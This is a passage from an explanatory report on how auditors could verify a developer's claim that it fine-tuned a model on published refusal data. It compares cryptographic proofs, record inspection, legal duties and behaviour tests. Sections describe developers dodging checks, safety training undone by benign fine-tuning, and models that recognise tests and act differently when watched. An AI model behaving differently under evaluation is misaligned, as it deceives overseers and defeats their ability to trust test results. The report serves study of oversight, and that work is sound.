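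The proposed remedy is a monitor that checks where the program writes in memory and which functions it calls. In tests, requests to small neural networks took about twice as long on average with the monitor, and requests to decision trees took 7% longer. The tests covered only these simple classifiers, not the training of a language model.

The hardware also limits which developers can use this method. Each fine-tuning experiment used one H100. Large models need training across many machines, which Chantasantitam and colleagues leave to future work. For developers with older chips, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes keeping the model's state on a protected ordinary processor and sending the heavy calculations to an unprotected AI chip. The protected processor then repeats a random sample of those calculations.

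### Committing first and spot-checking later

A third approach accepts the developer's account by default and relies on random checks and financial penalties. OVIG, which Su and colleagues published in June 2026, uses repeated training like the transcript checks, but adds rules about who commits to what and when:

1. A customer publishes the starting model, the data, the training rules and the tolerance for differences between chips.
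2. The company doing the training pays a deposit, trains the model and commits to checkpoints taken at regular intervals.
3. A random number that nobody could have known earlier determines which intervals a committee will repeat.
4. The company gets its payment and deposit back if every repeated interval passes. Otherwise, it loses the payment and some or all of the deposit.

Besides skipped data, Su and colleagues tested three other shortcuts: reusing old updates, calculating with less precision than declared, and altering the input data. They ran these tests on a language model and three other models. In each test they tampered with 200 of 1,000 intervals, and the check caught all 200 and rejected none of the others. Attempts to nudge models toward chosen wrong answers also failed, even when the committee compared results only every 2,000 steps.

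OVIG is designed to catch only deviations that change the gradients of the trained weights by more than the tolerance. It excludes attacks on the optimizer's internal state, which carries information from one update to the next. It also assumes that most committee members are honest and that companies respond to financial incentives. The committee needs the data to repeat the training, so the data isn't private. A developer could use OVIG for a published refusal dataset, but would also have to disclose the rest of its fine-tuning mixture.

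The size of the deposit matters more for a safety claim than for ordinary outsourced training. Su and colleagues show that honesty pays better than cheating if

(*p* − *f*)(*R* + *L*) > *S* + (1 − *p*)*V*

Here *p* is the chance of catching the cheat, *f* the chance of wrongly rejecting honest work, *R* the payment, *L* the part of the deposit at risk, *S* the training cost saved by cheating and *V* any other benefit of undetected cheating. For a run of a million steps on rented chips, with 5% of it checked, they calculate a deposit of about $493.

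Leaving out 20,000 refusals saves almost nothing in training costs, but a developer might gain a lot from a model that refuses less. Suppose that gain is $10 million, *f* is 0.5%, and nobody pays the developer for the training. If the committee has a 95% chance of catching the omission, the developer must stand to lose at least $530,000. If the developer cheats in only one interval and the committee checks 5% of them, the figure rises to about $211 million. A regulator could impose a fine instead of requiring a deposit, but it would have to set the amount by the same calculation.

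### What these methods leave unproved

A commitment fixes a file's contents but doesn't show that they match the developer's description. A developer could commit to a file named "refusals" that contains harmful answers, train on it and produce a valid proof. If the dataset is published, the auditor can prevent this by checking that the committed examples match the published ones. A confidential dataset is harder to check, but the auditor could choose 300 committed examples at random and ask to see them. This sample would include at least one harmful answer about 95% of the time if 1% of the dataset were harmful, but only about 26% of the time if 0.1% were.

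A developer that won't show even a sample of its data could answer questions about it with further proofs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first proves that its committed data produced its committed weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the data and weights, such as how many examples in the full mixture a particular classifier labels as harmful answers. The count would be only as reliable as the classifier, and someone would still have to read the training program to check that it learned from the refusals.

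These methods also can't rule out further training. A developer could complete the certified run, train the model further to make it more willing to comply with requests, and release that version. It could also release a different model altogether. The certificate would still be true of the weights it covers, so the auditor must separately confirm that the public is using those weights.

Even a valid certificate of how a model behaves can mislead. In July 2026, Luck and colleagues showed that a model can pass a cryptographically certified test on data its developer already knew and then fail on new data of the same kind. They propose that the developer commit to the model and its training data before the auditor draws the test examples, so that the examples are independent of both. They also advise against reusing test data once a developer has seen much of it. For a safety audit, the auditor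 would have to write or collect new harmful requests each time, because every developer already has the 20,000 published ones.

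## The view that inspection and legal duties do the work

Even with cryptographic proofs and attestations, somebody must still read the training program, look at the data and confirm which model the public is using. On this view, people should do that work from the start. An auditor with access to the company's premises, files and staff can ask directly whether the developer trained on the 20,000 refusals, and the developer faces a penalty if it lies.

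Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar proposal in September 2026, which *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes. He asked every leading AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

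Inspecting a developer's files avoids several problems that weaken tests on its model. The files contain the responses the developer trained on, so an auditor could see whether it had replaced the published refusals, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. The auditor can also inspect files from reinforcement learning, which leaves no fixed refusals to test for. Nobody has to plant marks before training. The auditor can also count the examples the developer used, whereas a statistical test needs well over a thousand pairs to tell 90% use from full use.

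### What an auditor could examine

Engineers keep records of training runs because they need them to find errors and share computers. Four kinds bear directly on the refusal claim.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data manifest (a list of files, versions and counts) | Which requests and responses the team selected, and how often it repeated them | Whether the run used that list |
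| Job logs | When the run took place, which files it loaded, how many steps it took and which checkpoint it saved | Whether the program gave the refusals any weight |
| Code history | How the program loaded and weighted the data, and who changed it | Whether the engineers ran that version |
| Staff testimony | Why the team added or dropped data, and what training came later | Anything the witnesses don't know or won't admit |

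The auditor can check these records against one another. Training on a mixture the size of Tülu 3's, in batches of 128, takes 7,339 steps per pass with the 20,000 refusals and 7,183 without them. A developer that dropped the refusals and falsified the manifest would also have to change the step count in the job log, and probably the checkpoint numbers and the record of chip time. If it had replaced the refusals with 20,000 other examples, the step count would be unchanged, so the auditor should also open the files the job loaded. The auditor could also demand a full training transcript and repeat part of the run.

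Documents may not be enough. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. To check the refusal claim, an auditor could separately interview the employees who assembled the dataset, launched the run and approved the release, then compare their accounts with the logs.

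Employees may also come forward. If ten of them know that the company left out the refusals, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If only two know, the chance is 19%. Leaving out a dataset can take a one-line change to a settings file, so few employees may know.

A company can also employ its own auditors. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a department that reports to the board and can interview staff and read logs and code. Its findings would give an outside auditor a second set of records to compare with the engineers', though they wouldn't be independent evidence. Gomez and colleagues say that access to technical material makes leaks more likely, and consider safeguards such as secure reading rooms and time limits. They also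 warn that assurance about a model's behavior goes out of date quickly as new jailbreaks appear. New jailbreaks don't affect a finding about which data the developer used in a completed run, although each new model needs its own finding.

### What EU law lets the Commission see

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training. Under Annex XI, the documentation must cover the type and source of the data, how the developer filtered it, the number of data points and their main characteristics. For models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, it must also describe in detail any adaptations, "including alignment and fine-tuning". The entry for a refusal dataset could thus give its source and its size, 20,000 data points. But the annex requires only a description of the data, and developers may adjust the documentation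 to a model's size and risk.

The public sees less. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the notice as covering every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, but adds that developers need only describe some datasets "in a general manner". Another law firm, Slaughter and May, says the form asks for a narrative description of user data and synthetic data. Many refusal datasets are synthetic, so they would fall into this category. The summary is partly meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights, which may explain why it focuses on where text came from. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra named no refusal dataset, and the form may require only a general description.

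Article 91 lets the Commission demand more than developers must publish, including the documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether a developer has complied with the Act. Because the documentation must describe the training data, the Commission could arguably demand manifests and job logs to check that description. It would only be checking the description's accuracy, since the Act doesn't require developers to train on a particular set of refusals.

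Article 92, which came into force on August 2, 2026, allows the Commission to evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and request source code if the answers are insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, sets out the details. The Commission can also request the model's weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and can require the developer to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' access.

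The regulation's list of what the Commission can request doesn't mention training data, but the list is open-ended and may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Employees who prepare fine-tuning data can presumably see it, so the Commission could argue that its experts should see it too. A developer could answer that the regulation grants access to a model, and that a dataset isn't part of one.

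Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission generally has five years to impose the fine. The same maximum applies to other breaches of the Act, such as failing to provide access to a model. Article 101 does not list false claims in blog posts, so the auditor would want the developer to repeat the claim in its documentation or in an answer to the Commission.

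Many developers have also signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under its commitment 8, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, a company must make someone responsible for assessing how it manages systemic risk and report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company can choose who does the assessment. The commitment doesn't let outsiders see the fine-tuning data, but the reports could help the Commission decide what to ask for.

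### What American state laws add

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about such risk or about whether they follow their framework. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

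SB 53 gives outsiders no right to see training data. It could still penalize the company for a false refusal claim if the company included the claim in its framework, or if the refusals concerned catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons. The law probably wouldn't cover a false claim about refusing to forge prescriptions.

The law also protects employees who work on critical safety risks and report violations or serious dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. These protections might not cover an engineer who only prepares data. California's general whistleblower law protects employees more broadly when they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. The EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act.

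In 2026 three states passed laws on outside audits of AI companies. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the laws. The group campaigns for such legislation and advised lawmakers on some of it.

| Law | What it does | Whether it reaches fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires annual independent audits of frontier developers, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication | Possibly, depending on what the company's safety framework promises |
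| California SB 813 | Tells a state agency to convene groups that will write standards for auditing organizations | Not yet, though the standards could include it |
| California AB 1405 | Sets up a state register of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from the work | No, it governs who may audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | Directs a state commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors | No, and lawmakers may not consider a licensing bill until early 2027 |

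Illinois comes closest to requiring what an auditor of the refusal claim would need. Governor JB Pritzker has signed SB 315, which requires developers to publish a framework covering their measures against catastrophic risk. If a framework lists fine-tuning on refusals among those measures, an auditor has reason to ask whether the fine-tuning took place. A company could avoid the question by describing its measures in general terms.

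### How large a penalty has to be

Su and colleagues' deposit formula also gives a rough test for fines if we leave out training costs, payments and wrongful penalties. A fine of *L* deters a developer from telling a lie that would gain it *V* only if the chance of getting caught is greater than *V*/(*V* + *L*). The table assumes that *V* is 10 million dollars or euros.

| Maximum penalty | Chance of getting caught needed to deter the lie |
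|---|---|
| €600 million (AI Act, for a company with a turnover of €20 billion) | 1.6% |
| €15 million (AI Act, for a company with a turnover of €500 million or less) | 40% |
| $1 million (SB 53, for one violation) | 91% |

The AI Act could therefore deter a large company even if the Commission rarely investigated, as long as it was willing to impose fines near the maximum. But Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate, and the Commission might not think a false statement about one small dataset justified a €600 million fine. Under SB 53, damage to the company's reputation would probably matter more than the fine.

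### Lawsuits over public statements

Consumer-protection law can apply to claims that a company makes only in public. On October 14, 2026, attorneys general sued OpenAI in eight separate state courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the suits rely on state consumer-protection laws. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of claiming ChatGPT is safe when the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to commit suicide. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

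These allegations concern what ChatGPT does and how OpenAI describes it. The states can try to prove them from conversations and public statements, including any published specification of how the model should behave, without learning which data OpenAI used. But either side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents and sworn testimony. If OpenAI cited its safety training in its defense, the states could ask for records of it.

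Such cases can involve far larger sums than the fines under SB 53. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the states sued after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. But a suit might take years, and it usually begins after people say they have been harmed.

### Outside auditors in late 2026

The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls it nonbinding.

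In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the other deadlines. By December 31, each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

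The accord doesn't clearly cover training data. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as wanting controls to ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could check such controls without looking at any fine-tuning data. The companies could still ask their auditors to confirm claims about training, and an auditor hired in December could do so for models already in use if the records still exist.

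Anthropic has gone further with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. It explained that some training information is too commercially sensitive to publish, so outsiders should examine it inside the company and report their conclusions. This reasoning applies directly to fine-tuning data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

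METR might be able to check a refusal claim with that access and Amodei's promise that evaluators would assess training pipelines. Its published assessments of Anthropic's models in the fall of 2026 were instead about how far AI can do or speed up AI research. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. An auditor of training data would also use questionnaires and interviews, but would need the manifests and logs to check the answers.

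### Whether the auditor is independent

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, who may hope to be hired again. The Transparency Coalition replies that accounting firms work the same way and stake their reputations on their audits. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's false accounts. But the threat of ruin had not stopped Andersen from approving those accounts, and investors had already relied on them.

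METR avoids the most obvious conflict because it is funded by donations and did the Mythos 5.1 assessment under an unpaid agreement, though AI companies have given it free access to models. Gyges argues that it still isn't independent, because some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, it shares a building with some of those employees, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor whom Krywko interviewed, called placing evaluators alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

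A regulator that appoints the auditor can remove part of this conflict. When the European Commission chooses experts under its new regulation, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any developer, and whether they had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. Developers can object to the Commission's choice but can't choose the experts themselves. The Commission could also send a second expert to check the first one's work. That check is easier for a question of fact, such as whether a job loaded a certain file, than for a judgment about how dangerous a model is.

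### What the auditor can publish

Companies usually keep the right to remove confidential material from an auditor's report. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers advance faster.

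METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Amodei has also said that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavorable.

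Redaction should be less of an obstacle for the refusal claim because the conclusion reveals so little. An auditor could report that the final run included 19,940 of the 20,000 published examples, twice each, without revealing the rest of the mixture. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, but they would know exactly what the auditor claimed to have found. The agreement should bar the company from removing those figures.

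### Whether enough people can do the work

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of models to require scarce AI safety specialists and secure access to training materials. If Illinois enforces annual audits while six large companies hire auditors under the accord, they may compete for the same few people.

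Checking one dataset needs a smaller team than judging whether a model is safe. An engineer who knows training software could trace the files and read the code, and an investigator with fraud experience could interview the staff. The auditor has more work if they must also look for data that cancels the refusals, because someone must then examine the other 919,344 examples in a mixture like Tülu 3's.

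### Records that the developer wrote itself

A more serious difficulty is that the company under suspicion supplies all the manifests, logs and code. METR (2025) obtained additional nonpublic evidence, in writing and in conversation, when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 risk report. METR said that it had to assume good faith on many claims, and that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

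An auditor can reduce this dependence by seeking records that others hold. A cloud company may have its own record of when the chips ran, and a contractor that wrote refusals will have invoices. Records from before anyone expected an audit are also harder to fake than a report written for the auditor, especially if the developer deposited hashes of its data at the time.

Inspectors can also check that the audited model is the one people use. They would hash the weights on the machines that serve the public, compare the result with the hash of the final checkpoint, and repeat the check on unannounced visits.

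## The view that behaviour should be tested instead of training data

On this view, auditors should send harmful requests to the finished model and count the unsafe answers, because what matters is whether the model refuses. Confirming that the developer trained on the 20,000 refusals doesn't show that the model will refuse a harmful request. A chatbot that explains how to forge a prescription is unsafe even if its developer trained it on examples of refusing.

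Testing behaviour needs much less cooperation from the developer than checking the training data. The auditor can test the model through an ordinary chat window, even if the developer kept no records or taught refusals by reinforcement learning. The developer can also keep its data secret and replace it with better data. For example, *Refuse without Refusal* describes models trained only on the explanations in refusals, without the refusal sentences. These models were about as safe as models trained on whole refusals, and they refused fewer harmless requests. A rule requiring developers to train on the 20,000 published refusals could have prevented that improvement.

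### Comparing a model before and after its safety measures

A score on the finished model doesn't show how much the safety measures contributed. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) propose testing two versions of each model. The first has no safety measures and refuses nothing, so testing it shows what the model could do for someone who bypassed those measures. The second is the public version, with its safety fine-tuning and any filters.

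Together, the two results can help the developer decide what to do next. If the first version has dangerous knowledge and the second refuses reliably, the developer can offer the model through a chat service but must guard the weights. If the first version lacks such knowledge and the second refuses poorly, release may be safe, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives.

Bowen and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI tried this on four models from 2024, asking each one 39 dangerous chemistry questions. GPT-4o complied with 50% of them, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10% to 15%. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70% to 75% on a multiple-choice chemistry test, so the difference in their compliance probably came from their safeguards rather than their knowledge. But the researchers could not get versions without safeguards, so they estimated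 the models' knowledge from multiple-choice questions that the public versions rarely refuse.

Even with both versions, an auditor learns only the combined effect of everything that differs between them, including any filters. A true "before" version may not exist, because developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together, and the company then has to build a "helpful-only" model for the test. Bowen and colleagues note that Meta reported tests "without guardrails" on models that still refused some requests.

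Open models allow a finer comparison. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on two collections of harmful requests. The table gives the share of final answers that an AI judge labeled unsafe.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
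| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement came in the supervised stage, where Ai2 used its refusal data. But that stage also taught the model to follow instructions, and that alone may have made it safer. Latif and colleagues also tested versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% to 55.7%, and a version trained to follow instructions had the lowest rate. Since these versions differ in both data and training goals, the comparison can't show which mattered.

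An auditor could isolate the effect of the 20,000 refusals by retraining copies of the base model with and without them, then giving every copy the same refusal test. The auditor would again need several copies of each kind, because chance affects behavior too. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1 billion parameters. When only the order of the fine-tuning examples changed, the share of jailbreak prompts that a model failed to refuse varied with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. With that much variation and five copies of each kind, a difference of less than about 3 points could easily be chance. The refusals might have a smaller effect than that if the rest of the mixture already taught the model to refuse.

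### Behavioral evidence and process evidence

Some developers publish a specification of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, published by the research organization GovAI, Chan (2026) distinguishes two kinds of evidence that a model follows its specification. Behavioral evidence comes from using the model or reading test results and incident reports. Process evidence comes from learning what the developer did to make the model comply. A refusal rate is behavioral evidence, and a confirmed claim about the 20,000 refusals would be process evidence.

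Chan finds gaps in both. A user may not notice that a model is manipulating them, and tests can miss failures that appear only in extremely long conversations. Some specified behaviors have no clear test. On process, xAI's August 2025 risk framework described no measures against unauthorized changes to the system prompt, although such a change had led its chatbot Grok to make antisemitic comments a month earlier.

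Chan wants developers to publish both test results for every behaviour in the specification and a general account of how the specification shaped the training data. But outsiders would find it hard to verify that account. Test results can also be hard to interpret, because it may not be clear whether 98% adherence is meaningfully better than 95%.

### Why a refusal reveals little about the data

A refusal usually shows itself in its first words. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that the first refusal token typically comes within the first 20 tokens of the answer. Safety training often changes little after that point. To measure how deep the change goes, researchers compare the finished model with the base model at each position *k* in the answer:

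depth(*k*) = average of KL( p(next token | finished model) ‖ p(next token | base model) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. According to *ShallowDefend* (2026), the divergence for current models is usually almost entirely in the first few tokens.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that training has little to teach a base model about the later part of a refusal, because a model that has just written "Sorry, I cannot" already tends to carry on refusing. The paper proves a version of this for the case where the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε. Training can then change the probabilities there at a rate of at most *C*√(2ε), where *C* limits how strongly the weights affect the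 model's raw scores. Cutting ε to a hundredth therefore cuts the maximum rate to a tenth. In two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but it leveled off around 0.5, well short of the near-certainty that the proof assumes.

Safety training can go deeper. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a method that trains models to reason about safety and keeps the divergence high throughout the answer. But where the change is shallow, a model may learn it as well from a few examples as from many. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on either 256 or about 10,000 safety examples. None of the four resulting models gave an unsafe answer on a standard benchmark. The same benchmark might not distinguish a developer that used all 20,000 refusals from one that used a few hundred.

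Models can also learn to refuse without any refusal dataset in fine-tuning. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that base models already refuse some harmful instructions. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes including refusal dialogues in the main training run. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes training a model to imitate a teacher model that researchers had altered to refuse nearly everything.

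Simple tests may not distinguish models with different training histories. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with 1.7 billion parameters, one whose main training run used ordinary filtered web text and two whose main training runs added safety methods. All three refused almost every direct harmful request, and clear differences appeared only in harder tests.

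Chang and colleagues' results make it unlikely that an auditor could identify a model's refusal data from the particular requests it fails to refuse. They gave 150 models the same safety training, including all three of Tülu 3's safety collections, and recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Two models built on the same base model had almost the same weak points, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the base models came from separate main training runs on the same data, and only a little further, to 0.779, when the main training runs used different data.

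The gap between models that shared a base model and models that did not was about the same when the researchers replaced Tülu 3's safety data with other public collections. An auditor who compared a developer's model with a reference model trained on the published refusals would therefore mostly be comparing the two models' main training runs.

### How safe behavior can disappear

A developer can also use all the data it claims and still release an unsafe model. Guo and colleagues trained their four models further on 100 ordinary instructions and answers, with no harmful content and no refusals. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got unsafe answers after this training.

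| Model | Safety examples used | Before | After updating all weights | After updating with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | About 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% |

The models could still refuse, since ten safety examples brought the unsafe rate back to 0%. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe version of a model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of its lost preference for refusing over complying. The researchers conclude that the extra training disrupts the last step, which turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal.

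When the researchers updated all the weights, the models trained on more safety data held up somewhat better, both across the two models and with a second set of harmless examples. This suggests that the full dataset can have a benefit that a refusal test misses, since all four models scored 0% before the extra training. The evidence comes from only two fairly small models, and the LoRA results for Qwen go slightly the other way.

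### How much a refusal test can miss

Tests cover only a small sample of what users might ask. If an auditor tries *n* harmful requests and gets no unsafe answers, the true unsafe rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

A perfect score on Bowen and colleagues' 39 questions would have ruled out only rates of unsafe answers above 7.4%. With 3,000 requests, the limit falls to 0.1%, which would still allow 1,000 unsafe answers per million harmful requests. The calculation also assumes that the auditor's requests resemble those that users send.

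A model's test results also depend on its settings. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out their reasoning first. Latif and colleagues found that turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate of the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 31.7% to 40.8%, with the same weights. The rate also rose at the other three sizes they tested. An auditor who tested only one setting would therefore have the wrong figure for the other.

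Evidence about the training data can help an auditor find these gaps but can't fill them, because a model may not learn what its data was meant to teach. If the 20,000 refusals include almost nothing about self-harm, for example, the auditor knows to test that subject more thoroughly.

### Models that recognize a test

A more awkward problem is that a model may behave differently when it can tell that somebody is testing it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the difference as

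ED = *P*(test) − *P*(use)

where *P* is the rate of some behavior, such as giving unsafe answers. In their example, a model misbehaves in 5% of tests, and a regulator will accept up to 10% in real use. If other evidence puts ED at −20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 5% + 20% = 25%, and the model that passed should have failed.

Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. Vishwarupe and colleagues also show that a single average over test-like and realistic conditions can't reveal whether a model behaves differently in the two. A model that always misbehaves in one condition and never in the other has the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. The auditor has to measure the two conditions separately, which requires requests that the model can't distinguish from real ones.

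Current models recognize some tests. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic examined its models' internal activations and found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of those in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Models mention their suspicions less often. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that such remarks give only a lower limit on how often a model is aware of being tested.

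The effect of recognizing a test on a model's behaviour is less clear. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% when it didn't. But the tasks that made it suspicious might also have been easier to refuse. Experiments that directly alter a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which this changed safety-related behaviour, though the size and even the direction of the change varied between models. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might behave worse in a test because it recognizes that its actions have no real consequences.

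*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which a reasoning model behaved much the same whether or not it said it was being tested, but it also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model under evaluation seemed to recognize the test. Training records and job logs don't depend on how the model acts while an auditor is watching.

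### When the claim itself matters

People also rely on what a company says it did. Chan notes that government clients may want evidence that a model will be objective, and that US procurement guidance lets agencies ask vendors what they did to make the model's output factual. If a developer tells such a client that it trained on the 20,000 refusals but didn't, the statement is false however well the model behaves. A client who discovers the lie has reason to doubt the company's other statements, including test results the client can't repeat.

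The table sets out the four possible combinations for the developer in the running example. It assumes that every test works as intended.

| What happened | Refusal test | Before-and-after comparison | Evidence about the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the refusals, and the model is safe | Pass | Unsafe answers fall, for whatever reason | Supports the claim |
| Used the refusals, but the model is unsafe | Fail | Little lasting improvement | Supports the claim, perhaps more weakly after later training |
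| Didn't use them, but the model is safe | Pass | Unsafe answers fall if other training or filters did the work, but not if the base model already refused | Doesn't support the claim |
| Didn't use them, and the model is unsafe | Fail | Little or no improvement | Doesn't support the claim |

A refusal test gives the same result in the first and third rows, so it can't show whether the claim is true. Suppose 95% of models trained on the refusals would pass, as would 90% of models trained on other safety data instead. If half of all such claims are true, a pass raises the probability that this one is true from 50% to only about 51%. Evidence about the data can't show whether the model is safe, because it supports the claim in both the first and second rows, and one of those models is unsafe.

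The difference between the first and third rows matters more to some customers than to others. A hospital that uses the model as supplied can mostly rely on refusal tests. One that plans to fine-tune it on its own documents has more reason to ask about the safety data, because two models that pass the same test may not refuse equally well after fine-tuning. It should also repeat the refusal test afterwards, whatever the developer's records show.

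## Where the views part: access and ways to pass a check falsely

Supporters of the five views disagree about how much an auditor has to see and how easily a developer could pass a check without having done what it claims. The answers depend on each other, because each added level of access lets the auditor rule out some false claims but not others.

### Seven levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities, and white-box access adds the weights and the ability to fine-tune. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documentation and internal test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats this last kind as separate from the others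 because a company can show its data without its weights, or the reverse.

A claim about refusal data needs finer steps:

| Access | Checks that become possible | What developers offer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Refusal tests; planted marks that show up in ordinary answers | Open to anyone for a public model |
| Log-probabilities | Statistical tests for the dataset; watching for later changes | Some companies return them for the likeliest tokens |
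| Fine-tuning access | Training on part of the dataset to see how answers to the rest change; testing how easily refusals disappear | OpenAI offered it for GPT-3.5 by early 2024 |
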